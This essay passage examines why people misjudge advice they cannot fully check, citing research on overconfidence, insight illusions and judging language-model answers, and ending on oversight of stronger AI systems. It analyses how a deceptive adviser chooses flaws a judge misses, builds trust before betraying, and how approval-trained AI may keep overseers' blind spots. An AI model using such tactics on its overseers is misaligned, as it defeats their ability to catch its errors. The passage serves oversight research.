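Finding a flaw in an argument as a whole takes more than checking each line, because a reader can approve every line and still be wrong to accept the proof. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) asked eight mathematics undergraduates to judge four attempted proofs that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. One attempt instead proved the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3, so is n². The students tended to focus on surface features, and fewer than half of their first judgements were correct. By the end of the interview, after they had gone back over the arguments, about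 four-fifths were correct. They evidently knew enough to catch more errors than they did at first, but had not asked whether the argument proved what it was supposed to prove.

Greater skill doesn't remove the difficulty of judging. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013) showed a short calculus proof to 109 research mathematicians, who disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. Those who accepted it usually didn't change their minds after reading another mathematician's objection. Paul Christiano's view is that people can usually recognise a flaw once somebody points it out, but they also have to agree that it counts as a flaw.

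A judge comes closest to needing a producer's skill when the advice leaves something out. He has to think of the missing precaution or the opponent's best reply himself, unless somebody else names it. Once he has the reply, he may be able to see immediately that it refutes the advice, as with the capture of Max's queen.

Sometimes even that is not enough. An engine's analysis could not help the player rated 1450, although its moves were all legal and none was missing. He needed a sense of how good the final position was, which players also rely on to find their own moves.

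## Why does a choice feel surer than it is?

One of the chess players described earlier was 70% sure that a liar was his honest adviser, and another trusted a liar with 75% confidence after questioning it at length. Neither was careless, because someone who searches advice for a flaw and finds none has good reason to become more confident in it. How much more confident he should be depends on how likely he was to notice a flaw if there was one, which is hard for people to estimate.

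### What it is worth to find nothing wrong

Suppose a judge receives 200 pieces of advice, 100 sound and 100 flawed. He accepts each piece unless he finds a flaw in it. If he catches 90% of the flawed pieces, he accepts the other 10 along with all the sound ones, so 100 of the 110 pieces he accepts are sound, or 91%. If he catches only 20%, he accepts 80 flawed pieces, and 100 of the 180 he accepts are sound, or 56%.

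Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives the general formula. Let *p* be the probability that the advice is sound before the judge looks at it, and *s* his detection rate. If he finds no flaw, then

probability that the advice is sound = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s))

The formula divides the chance that the advice is sound by the chance that it passes at all. Sound advice always passes, and flawed advice passes with probability 1 − s.

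A judge who believes his detection rate is 90% when it is really 20% will be 91% confident when he should be 56% confident. He may have searched honestly and done the arithmetic correctly, and be overconfident only because he overestimated his detection rate.

| Detection rate (s) | Sound 20% of the time before checking | Sound 50% of the time before checking | Sound 80% of the time before checking |
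|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 24% | 56% | 83% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 89% |
| 90% | 71% | 91% | 98% |

The mistake does more damage when the adviser is unreliable. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, the overconfident judge is 98% sure when he should be 83% sure. If the adviser is right 20% of the time, the judge is 71% sure of advice that is probably wrong.

The formula holds only if the judge never objects to sound advice. In practice he sometimes will, as in the first deception chess game, where the honest adviser proposed a pawn sacrifice that looked suspicious to the others. If a judge sees 100 pieces of sound advice and 100 pieces of flawed advice, and objects to 20% of each, he accepts 80 of each. Half of the advice he accepts is sound, the same share as before he checked it, so his checking was useless.

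Someone who is unsure how often he detects flawed advice should be less confident than he might expect. If he thinks detection rates of 90% and 20% are equally likely, he should expect to miss 45% of flawed advice, the average of 10% and 80%. He should then be about 69% confident, which is closer to the 56% justified by the lower detection rate than to the 91% justified by the higher one.

Looking again helps only if the second look can find what the first one missed. If a judge had a fresh 20% chance of noticing a flaw each time, ten looks would give him an 89% chance of finding it. But he usually misses a flaw because he doesn't know it could exist, so the tenth look is no better than the first. Dunning gives the example of a couple who make their house safe for a new baby by putting gates on the stairs and a barrier round the fireplace, and finding out what to do about electrical sockets.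 Then they relax, without having thought about poisonous houseplants or the cords of window blinds, which can strangle a child. Checking the house ten times with the same list could make them feel surer each time without revealing either danger.

Engineers allow for such gaps with a margin of safety. Dunning mentions that architects calculate how much concrete a building needs to remain stable and then use eight times as much. A chess player choosing a move or a patient deciding on an operation seldom has such a margin.

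### Flaws chosen to get past the judge

Some flaws are harder to detect than others, and a deceptive adviser can choose which kind to make. The nursing students in the previous section noticed 92% of glove errors, 24% of cleaning-solution errors and 15% of swab errors. Suppose a student checked a colleague's work equally well, and the three kinds of error were equally common. She would detect about 44% of errors overall, and if half of the colleague's dressings were sound, she could be 64% confident in one that passed her check. A colleague who wanted to harm the patient would make errors only with swabs. She would then detect only 15% of errors and should be only 54% confident in a dressing that passed, but she would feel no difference.

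An adviser can also get flawed advice past a good judge by testing many flawed plans in advance. Suppose a judge catches 90% of flawed plans, and the adviser tests ten of them on somebody who reacts exactly as the judge would. If the judge's chances of catching each plan are independent, the chance that he would catch all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The rest of the time, at least one plan will pass, and the adviser presents only one that will. The judge's detection rate has in effect fallen from 90% to 35%, and he should be 61% confident in the plan rather than 91%. This can happen without any ill will. A salesman who drops every pitch that customers object to will end up with pitches they don't object to, whether or not the product is any good.

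In extreme cases, finding no flaw in advice should make a judge less confident in it, because honest advice sometimes looks odd and a liar can make sure his doesn't. If a judge sees 100 sound moves and 100 bad ones, and objects to 30 of the sound moves but only 10 of the bad ones, he accepts 70 sound moves and 90 bad ones. A move he accepts is then only 44% likely to be sound, down from 50% before he examined it.

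### With the answer in view

People can overestimate how often they detect bad advice even when no one is lying to them, possibly because an answer seems easier to find once they have seen it. A player who feels he would soon have found the adviser's move himself may think he could also spot its flaws.

*Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study* (Koriat and Bjork, 2005) describes several cases in which people fail to discount what they have been told. In one study, by Elizabeth Newton, people tapped out the rhythm of a well-known song and estimated how likely a listener was to recognise it. Their average estimate was 50%, but listeners recognised fewer than 3% of the songs. In another study, people who had solved an anagram were quite good at predicting how hard others would find it, while people who had the solution in front of them when they made the prediction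 were much less accurate.

Koriat and Bjork's experiments used pairs of words. In one, 20 students studied 48 pairs for five seconds each. After each pair, they estimated how likely they were to recall the second word later when they saw only the first. In some pairs, the first word normally brings the second to mind. For example, "kittens" makes 72% of people think of "cats". Other pairs ran in the opposite direction, such as "cats" followed by "kittens", where the first word makes only 2% of people think of the second. With both words on the screen, the two directions look equally easy to remember.

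| Type of pair | Predicted recall | Actual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Forward (kittens–cats) | 78.1% | 78.8% |
| Backward (cats–kittens) | 75.7% | 60.3% |
| Unrelated | 37.3% | 24.3% |

The students predicted their recall of the forward pairs almost perfectly, so they were not overconfident in general. They overestimated their recall when seeing the answer made a connection seem obvious that they would not have made without it. Koriat and Bjork call this error in prediction *foresight bias*, to contrast it with the better-known *hindsight bias*, an error in memory that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described in 1975. In hindsight bias, people who have learned the right answer misremember their earlier judgement and feel that they knew it all along.

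These were tests of memory, and none measured whether people who overrate their ability to find an answer also overrate their ability to find a flaw in it. But the cause that Koriat and Bjork propose applies quite directly to advice. Given the word "find", only 2.5% of people answer "seek", because words such as "lose" come to mind first. Someone who sees "find–seek" notices how well the two go together and doesn't think of "lose". Similarly, someone who sees an adviser's move followed by the opponent's expected reply may notice how naturally one leads to the other and not think of the reply that refutes the move. The player who was 75% confident when he trusted the liar made this kind of mistake, because he never asked whether Black could take the pawn.

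In a follow-up, *Illusions of competence during study can be remedied by manipulations*, Koriat and Bjork found that the bias shrank when students had already taken a memory test on such pairs, or when they made their predictions some time after studying them.

### When something clicks

A good explanation often produces a sudden feeling that everything fits. Psychologists call this an insight or "Aha" experience, and people may treat it as evidence that an idea is true. *The dark side of Eureka* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the feeling could make people believe a claim even when something other than the claim had caused the feeling.

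*Eureka moments have a "dark side"* (Warren, 2019) describes a study in which 300 participants read 26 statements, half of them false, that each had one word replaced by an anagram. One of the false statements was "The Cocos Islands are part of idnionsea". Participants had 20 seconds to unscramble the word, then saw the solution, said whether they had had an Aha experience and rated how true the statement was. They solved about 60% of the anagrams and reported an Aha on 39% of trials. They rated both true and false statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, and truer still when they had also had an Aha. The effect of solving the anagram with an Aha was moderately large, at 0.63 standard deviations.

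Unscrambling "Indonesia" gives no evidence about who owns the Cocos Islands, which belong to Australia. But believing the islands are Indonesian could partly cause the solving, rather than result from it. Someone who already believes this has a useful clue to the anagram, and is more likely to solve it and enjoy the moment of recognition.

A larger study, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022), helps to separate these explanations. It used claims that nobody can prove, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion", with the last word scrambled. In two samples of 1,500 people each, participants rated claims about 0.8 to 0.9 points higher on a 12-point scale when they reported an Aha. This comparison has the same weakness as the first study, but a second experiment randomly assigned people to different versions of the task. Those who unscrambled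 the word as part of the claim gave an average rating of 6.94, compared with 5.97 among those who rated the complete claim before doing any anagram. Since the groups differed only by chance in what they already believed, working on the puzzle seems to have made the claims more convincing.

In a further version, people unscrambled the word on its own, waited ten seconds and then saw the claim. Their average rating was 5.98, the same as without any puzzle first. The difference from the earlier version could come from the pause or from not having the claim in front of them while they worked on the anagram.

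An adviser's explanation can produce the same feeling, and the judge then has to work out exactly what he has understood. A reader who follows every capture in the liar's line from Willis's exercise understands how the line works, but not whether White is winning at the end.

### Knowing what a thing does and knowing how it works

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people think they understand everyday devices better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. Then they explained step by step how four of them worked, showing how each step caused the next. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism and read an expert's explanation.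 They rated their understanding lower afterward.

Rozenblit and Keil used the term *illusion of explanatory depth* for people's overestimation of how well they understand mechanisms. They found that people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, the plots of films or procedures such as cooking pasta. People might lower their ratings after any hard exercise because it has made them feel modest, but that would not explain this difference.

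*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who uses a zip every day feels that he understands zips. Someone judging a plan can make the same mistake. A homeowner who hears that a membrane will keep the damp out of his wall knows what the membrane is for, and may feel that he understands the plan. But he wouldn't notice that the builder had put it in the wrong place unless he knew how water gets into the wall and how the membrane stops it. A chess player who hears that a bishop retreat "protects the king" may also feel that he understands the move until he tries to say which attack it stops.

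The illusion may also be larger when answers are easy to get. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that it will grow as people get explanations from search engines and AI systems, partly because they may count what they can look up as knowledge and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. This is plausible, but the evidence about toilets and zips doesn't establish it.

### Longer explanations from language models

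*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell when an AI system is wrong. A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. When it answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can use the probability it gave its chosen option as a measure of its confidence. For short-answer questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true". People who use the model normally see its words but not these probabilities.

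Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. One group judged GPT-3.5's answers and another judged PaLM 2's, both to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. A third group judged GPT-4o mini's short answers to trivia questions. Each group had about 40 people.

When one of the model's right answers and one of its wrong answers are picked at random, guessing would identify the right one half the time. The model's own confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, while the confidence of people reading its explanations was higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time. By the signal-detection model in the third section, right and wrong answers were about one standard deviation apart in the model's own confidence, but only about a third of one apart in people's.

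People were also too confident about the multiple-choice answers. Some of this overconfidence may be due to the selection of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only 55% and 50% of them right. Participants who expected the models' usual accuracy would have overestimated them. That would not explain why participants had such trouble telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

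In a second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations of different lengths. Long ones were typically 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while the shortest responses, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in the answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no difference.

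A reader who knows too little about a subject to notice mistakes gains almost nothing by checking a longer explanation. He may still feel surer after finding no mistake in a hundred words than in nine, which seems reasonable because he has checked more. In terms of Bayes' rule, the longer explanation raised his belief about *s* without changing *s*.

Participants in the multiple-choice groups also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Their overall scores were within two percentage points of the models'. Unlike the chess players in Lebanon, who stuck too closely to answers they had already worked out, these participants had no earlier answers of their own and mostly lacked specialist knowledge.

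People were also less confident when the explanation began with "I am not sure" than with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, though their own answers were no more accurate. So the models' internal confidence was a useful guide to their reliability, but their ordinary explanations did not convey it. All three models are now old. Newer ones are right more often, but we can't tell from these figures whether their remaining mistakes are easier to see.

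### Why experience may not help

The tournament chess players surveyed in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* overrated themselves by an average of 89 points, even though every serious game changes a player's public rating, which should make tournament chess one of the best cures for overconfidence. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* adds that about 60% of them thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it too high. The surveys were anonymous, so players had little to gain by boasting.

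The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves the most, while the top-rated ones were well calibrated. The dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect applies to this pattern, but the average error across the whole sample is harder to attribute to luck in individual ratings. Patrick Heck, who led the research, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* that players would notice an 89-point gap, and that he "would not feel good about that match" if his opponent were rated that far above him.

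Someone who judges advice usually gets much worse feedback than a chess player, because he tends to hear about the flaws he caught and not those he missed. Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 flawed plans over his career and catches 20% of the flaws, which is 200 caught and 800 missed. If only 22 of the missed flaws ever come to light, he knows of 222 flaws. He will correctly count that he caught 90% of the flaws he knows about, and wrongly conclude that he catches 90% of all flaws. The same mistaken belief made the judge at the start of this section 91% confident.

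An outside examiner can reveal shortcomings that a person's own record leaves out. Dunning describes a study in which student interns performed common medical procedures while their tutors watched. All the interns thought they could draw blood well enough to teach others. The tutors agreed in only 10% of cases and judged that nearly half of the interns still needed supervision.

People rarely try the option they rejected. A homeowner who chooses between two contractors' plans for a damp wall never learns how the rejected plan would have turned out, because there is nothing like a chess engine to evaluate it.

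Good advisers make poor judgement even harder to notice. Suppose a homeowner must choose between two contractors' plans, each with an independent 90% chance of working. Both will work 81% of the time and neither 1% of the time, so his choice matters in only 18% of cases. If he tosses a coin, he will succeed 90% of the time, compared with 99% for someone with perfect judgement. Over 20 such choices, he has a 12% chance of never picking a plan that fails. On average he will pick two that fail, and he can put those down to bad luck. He may well credit his own judgement for results that he owes to his luck in having good contractors to choose from.

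Clear feedback doesn't always help either, because people may not use it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, Albert Mannes and Don Moore found that the more confident people were in their estimates of an uncertain quantity, the less they adjusted them after learning how accurate they had been. Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning proposed in 2018 that complete beginners are not overconfident, but quickly become so after a little learning and remain so until their skill catches up.

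### When confidence is informative

Confidence can still be justified. A player who sees the smothered mate described in the first section is right to be almost certain, because a flaw could only lie in Black's one legal reply, and he has checked it. He can see why his detection rate is close to 100%. After examining three replies to a quiet bishop retreat, he may feel just as sure, but he has no idea how many good replies he hasn't thought of.

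The feeling of insight also carries some information about the problem that produced it. In Laukkonen and colleagues' 2022 experiments, people solved more of the anagrams that gave them an Aha than of those that didn't, and earlier studies had found the same with other problems. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, researchers deliberately produced false insights by giving people anagrams that looked like words related to a subject they had in mind, but these insights felt weaker than true ones. A strong Aha is therefore better evidence than a faint one, provided it concerns the question the judge needs to answer.

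Practice improves calibration when feedback is immediate and unambiguous. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* reports that a lot of such practice can reduce overconfidence, but that people seldom get it. Without it, experience may make people more confident but no more accurate.

A person can also be overconfident on average and still know which of his judgements are better than others. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, asked chess and poker players to predict how well they would do compared with the other entrants. Both groups expected to do better than they did, but the chess players' predictions were still informative about their results, while the poker players' were no better than random guesses with some optimism added. Luck plays a larger part in poker, and poker players also know less about how good their opponents are. Somebody who subtracted the usual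 exaggeration could therefore use a chess player's forecast, but not a poker player's.

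## Can a novice judge the adviser instead of the advice?

Someone who doesn't know how often he misses flaws in advice may do better to judge the adviser. The philosophy paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two broad ways to decide between experts who disagree: assess the issue oneself or assess the experts. Assessing the issue looks hopeless for a novice, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage over him. But assessing the experts may also take knowledge he lacks.

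### Plato's two arguments

In Plato's *Charmides*, which W.R.M. Lamb translated in 1927, Socrates asks whether a person could have a general ability to tell who knows something and who doesn't. He uses medicine as his test case:

1. A doctor's knowledge is about health and disease.
2. To find out whether someone has this knowledge, an examiner has to ask whether what he says and does about health and disease is right.
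3. Only someone who knows medicine can tell whether it is right.
4. So only a doctor can tell a doctor from an impostor.

The weak point is the third step. The argument works only if a doctor's success is as hard to see as his reasoning, but a patient can tell whether his fever has gone even if he can't tell whether the diagnosis was well reasoned.

Plato's *Meno*, in Lamb's translation of 1924, contains a more general puzzle. Meno asks Socrates how he will look for something when he doesn't know what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma. A person has no need to look for what he already knows, and he can't look for what he doesn't know, because he doesn't know what to look for.

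A sudoku solver escapes the dilemma because she knows the rules that the finished grid must satisfy. To recognise an answer she doesn't already have, a person needs to know something else that settles what counts as the answer. A translator's note in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Meno* suggests that Meno's question is really whether knowing is all or nothing. If people can know part of a thing, they can use that part to recognise the rest.

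To recognise a good adviser, a novice needs a sign of competence that he can read without being competent himself and that an impostor can't easily fake.

### Evidence that a novice can use

*Experts* (Goldman 2001) answers the philosopher John Hardwig, who had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind because the layperson doesn't have the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that a novice can have his own reasons for thinking that the expert has good ones. He listed five possible sources of such reasons: the arguments the experts exchange, agreement from other experts, appraisals by other experts, evidence of interests and biases, and track records.

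Suppose Nora, a club player, has two coaches. Ivan recommends a quiet bishop retreat, while Olga recommends a pawn advance. Nora can't tell which move is better.

Nora can start by listening to Ivan and Olga argue. Goldman calls a statement *exoteric* if the novice can find out whether it is true and *esoteric* if she can't. Nora can use the board to check Ivan's claim that Black can simply take Olga's pawn, but not his claim that the retreat gives White lasting pressure. Goldman expects much of any expert's argument to be esoteric. Even when a novice accepts the evidence, she may be unable to tell how strongly it supports the conclusion.

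Nora can still learn something from how the argument goes. If Ivan answers each of Olga's points and she never answers his, that is some evidence that he knows more. Goldman gives less weight to quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing much. In Willis's written exercise, the deceptive adviser had a line of play ready for each question, which helped win the reader's trust.

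Nora can also look up her coaches' ratings and titles. Goldman treats degrees and licences as a form of agreement, because the people who award them agree that the holder has mastered what they consider fundamental. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the field that issues it, and he cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals have many credentials but doubtful expertise. Chess ratings avoid this problem because they come from results, but they measure playing strength, not honesty. The three advisers in the second deception chess game were all rated about 1900, and two of them were lying.

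Interests are often easier to discover. If Olga sells a course on openings that feature this pawn advance, and Nora has no other evidence, Nora should trust Ivan more. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis, by Mark Friedberg and colleagues, of published studies of new cancer drugs. Only 5% of the studies sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations. Bias may not explain the whole difference, since companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well.

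A novice may know that somebody has a motive to mislead her without knowing who. Alex knew that two of his three advisers wanted him to lose, but not which two. A bias shared by a whole field is also hard to detect, because the other experts a novice might consult have it too.

### When agreement adds nothing

Nora might ask other players at the club and side with the majority. Goldman shows that this can be a mistake even if they are all fairly reliable.

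Suppose the retreat is as likely to be sound as not before anyone gives an opinion. Ivan recommends such moves in 80% of the positions where they are sound and 20% of those where they aren't. His recommendation is therefore four times as likely if the move is sound, which raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to 80%. If a second player agrees with him, Nora should multiply the odds again by

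P(second agrees, given that Ivan recommends it and it is sound) / P(second agrees, given that Ivan recommends it and it is unsound)

The result depends on how the second player came to agree.

| How the second player decides | Ratio | Probability that the retreat is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Always copies Ivan | 1 | 80% |
| Backs 40% of Ivan's moves, whether sound or not | 1 | 80% |
| Checks Ivan's analysis, then backs 90% of his sound moves and 60% of his unsound ones | 1.5 | 86% |
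| Analyses the position alone and is as accurate as Ivan | 4 | 94% |

The player who backs 40% of Ivan's moves is no more likely to agree when Ivan is right than when Ivan is wrong, so his agreement is no evidence that a move is good. He may look independent because he often disagrees. The player who checks Ivan's analysis has been influenced by Ivan, but his agreement is some evidence, because he sometimes catches a mistake.

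A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. If three players favour the retreat but two of them are copying the third, the three count as one opinion and multiply the odds by 4. If two other players, who are just as accurate, analyse the retreat separately and reject it, each divides the odds by 4. The probability that the retreat is sound then falls to 20%.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who doesn't know whether experts influence one another may assume that they don't. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have often learned from the same person. If two coaches learned the retreat from the same textbook, Nora has only one independent opinion, even if the coaches have never met.

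Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. A copier's opinion could help Nora in at least one way. The calculation above assumes she knows how accurate Ivan is. If she doesn't, and a strong player has decided to copy him after watching him for years, that decision is evidence that he is good. It is evidence about Ivan, though, and ten players who copy him because everybody else does would not add to it.

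### What a track record can show

Goldman thinks that past success may be a novice's best evidence, and he also uses it to answer the *Charmides*. A statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. In 2001, an ordinary person could not have said whether there would be an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have knowledge that others lack, and people can establish this without acquiring the knowledge themselves.

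A driver may not know why his car won't start, but he can tell whether it starts after a mechanic has worked on it. There are many wrong repairs and few right ones, so repeated success is unlikely to be luck. Goldman notes that experts of this kind can both recognise the right treatment when someone else proposes it and come up with it themselves. The driver can judge a mechanic without either ability. Once he has found a good one, he can also place some trust in the people she has trained or recommends.

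The driver needs to see enough repairs. Suppose one coach gives good advice 80% of the time and another 60%. After ten pieces of advice from each, the better coach will have the better record only about 78% of the time. They will be tied 12% of the time, and the worse coach will be ahead 10%. With forty from each, the better coach will be ahead about 97% of the time. A patient choosing a surgeon rarely sees forty operations by each one, and a juror comparing two expert witnesses, as Goldman points out, usually can't check their records at all.

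The cases also have to be comparable. Suppose Dr Adler succeeds in 95% of easy operations and 70% of hard ones, while Dr Brandt succeeds in 90% and 60%. Adler is better at both. But if 80 of Adler's last 100 operations were hard and 80 of Brandt's were easy, Adler has 75 successes and Brandt has 84. A patient who compared only the totals would pick the worse surgeon. Likewise, a coach's record in tactical positions is weaker evidence about his advice on a quiet bishop retreat than about his advice on tactics.

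Even a long record of comparable cases can mislead a novice if the adviser knows which cases matter. One of the liars in deception chess planned to build trust with good moves before betraying Alex. Suppose that, of 100 advisers, 80 are honest, 10 lie from the start and 10 give good advice until the stakes are high. If routine decisions expose everyone who lies from the start, 80 of the remaining 90 advisers are honest, which raises the proportion from 80% to 89%. Further routine successes can't raise it more, because the remaining liars have the same records as the honest advisers. A test could separate them only if the liars mistook it for the high-stakes decision they were waiting for.

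### Advisers who compete to be followed

People may also read a track record badly. Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues tested this in seven studies with 802 participants (*Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, 2021). In each of 20 rounds, a participant chose one of two computer-controlled advisers, whose recommendation decided his bet on black or white. Both advisers received the same evidence about which colour was more likely to win. The participant saw both recommendations and then learned which colour had won.

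One adviser always reported the evidence truthfully. The other, which the researchers call strategic, did so whenever the participant had chosen that adviser. When the participant had ignored the strategic adviser and the evidence was weak, it recommended the opposite colour with moderate confidence.

The researchers' model of the participant shows why this might work. He gives the advisers weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, which add up to 1, and follows the one with the higher weight. After each round he updates them:

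new *w*₁ = *w*₁*c*₁² / (*w*₁*c*₁² + *w*₂*c*₂²)

Here *c* is the probability that an adviser gave to the colour that won. Suppose the chosen adviser has a weight of 0.8, the ignored one has 0.2, and the chosen adviser truthfully gives black a probability of 4/9. If the ignored adviser gives the same figure, the weights don't change. If it says black is certain to win and black wins, its weight rises to 0.2 / (0.8 × (4/9)² + 0.2), or about 0.56, and the participant switches to it. If white wins, its weight falls to zero. Boldly contradicting the chosen adviser is therefore a good gamble for an ignored one.

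The participants behaved much like the model. In all seven studies, when the evidence was weak, they chose the strategic adviser more often as the rounds went on, though in one study the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Groups of five who voted and pairs who discussed their choice also favoured the strategic adviser. People playing alone were most likely to switch advisers when they had lost a bet and the adviser they ignored had named the other colour.

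The strategic adviser was never more accurate than the honest one, but it could impress people by contradicting the honest one when that adviser turned out to be wrong. Once people chose the strategic adviser, the honest one agreed with it and had no chance to impress them in the same way. A participant who counted every disagreement, including those in rounds he won, could have compared the two more fairly. He might still have needed more than 20 rounds to tell them apart. If the evidence favours one colour by 55% to 45%, an adviser who follows it will be right in 11 rounds out of 20 on average, and one who always contradicts it will be right in 9.

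Participants lost nothing by preferring the strategic adviser, because it told the truth whenever they relied on it. The studies show that an adviser can gain influence without earning it. They don't test what happens when such an adviser starts lying to the people who follow it.

### Fields without a plain test

Everyone in the lottery saw which colour had won, but C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020) considers fields where outsiders can't tell whether an expert has succeeded.

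Nguyen calls a field *obvious* if an average adult can read the results of some test of expertise. Anybody can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target. Most passengers can't follow aeronautical engineers' calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash, so they have reason to trust the profession and the licences it awards. A field is *subtle* if it has no such test. For example, Nguyen says he can't tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage.

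Outsiders can sometimes check a subtle field through an obvious one. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and outsiders can see that reactors work. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such link a *cognitive island*. Only people who already have expertise in such a field can identify its experts. He thinks morality and art appreciation are likely examples. Other fields come close for a time, as high finance may have before the mortgage crash.

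Chess is one of the easiest fields in which a novice can identify experts, since anyone who knows the rules can see who won. But a beginner deciding on a single quiet move can't use those results if he has no record of his adviser's earlier advice.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that moral advice is useless, because people who need it can't identify an expert and people who can identify one don't need the advice. This dilemma has the same form as the one in the *Meno*. Nguyen answers that most people are neither complete novices nor perfect experts. He imagines a friend who takes moments to reach moral conclusions that take him a month. He can recognise that she is reliable and still benefit from her advice in an emergency.

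Someone who rates advisers by how often they agree with him faces a harder problem. He could recognise his equals this way, but anyone wiser would sometimes disagree with him and seem wrong. Nguyen replies with the example of a student whose academic adviser keeps challenging his views with new arguments. The student usually decides that these arguments are better than his own, which gives him reason to think that the adviser knows more than he does.

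This is a plausible account of how people recognise someone stronger than themselves, but it assumes the student is right that the arguments are better. A clever sophist would also keep changing the student's mind. In an obvious field, results would eventually distinguish the sophist from the sage. On an island, the student has only his own judgement, and if it is bad he will pick bad advisers, who will make it worse. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber* and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

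A novice might avoid having to choose advisers by listening to everybody. Nguyen describes computer simulations by Bert Baumgaertner in which agents did this. Their beliefs became more accurate only when Baumgaertner assumed that confident agents were more likely to be right. Without that assumption, the beliefs that spread were the most deeply entrenched ones.

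## How well do people judge the work of stronger AI systems without help?

A chess player can follow an engine's advice based on its record alone, but to know whether a particular move is good, he has to judge the work of something that plays far better than he does. People face the same problem with AI systems that write programs, propose research or argue about policy, where the results are often harder to see than in chess.

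Advice from a machine can be hard to judge for different reasons. An engine's move may be sound but too deep for the player to follow. A language model's explanation may contain plausible mistakes. If developers trained a system to win people's approval, its remaining mistakes may be the ones people overlook.

Experiments also differ in what they ask people to do. In some, people choose between two answers, so guessing makes them right half the time. In others, they see a single answer and decide whether to accept it, so accepting every answer makes them right as often as the adviser is. Success rates from the two kinds of experiment are therefore not comparable.

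### Engine lines that are hard to follow

Along with its evaluation, an engine gives the line of best moves for both sides that leads to it. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimated how difficult these lines are for players of different strengths. At each step he took the gap Δ between the best and second-best moves, in centipawns, and assumed that a player picks the better of the two with probability

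p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ₀ is roughly the smallest difference the player can see. He set it at 100 for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. For a line of eight half-moves, four by each side, he multiplied the eight probabilities to get the chance of finding the whole line. He then converted that chance into a measure of difficulty called entropy:

entropy = −log₂(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈)

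A forced move adds nothing to the entropy, and a choice the player can only guess at adds one bit, so the maximum is 8 bits. Barthelemy treats 4 bits, or 16 equally likely outcomes, as about the most people can manage.

Suppose the best move is 50 centipawns better than the next at every step. The formula then gives these results:

| Player | Chance of finding each move | Chance of finding the whole line | Entropy |
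|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 62% | 2% | 5.5 bits |
| Intermediate | 73% | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Expert | 99% | 95% | 0.1 bits |

Barthelemy applied the measure to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. For beginners, the average entropy stayed between 6 and 7 bits throughout the game. Beginners and intermediate players often faced lines with entropy above 4 bits even when one side was well ahead, while experts faced them mainly in nearly level positions. He concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for anyone but experts.

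This is a calculation in which no player judged anything. The values of Δ₀ are rough assumptions based on an earlier study. The measure also counts a choice as difficult when the two best moves are almost equal, even though picking the worse one loses almost nothing. If the two moves were exactly equal at every step, the entropy would be the full 8 bits, although either move would be safe.

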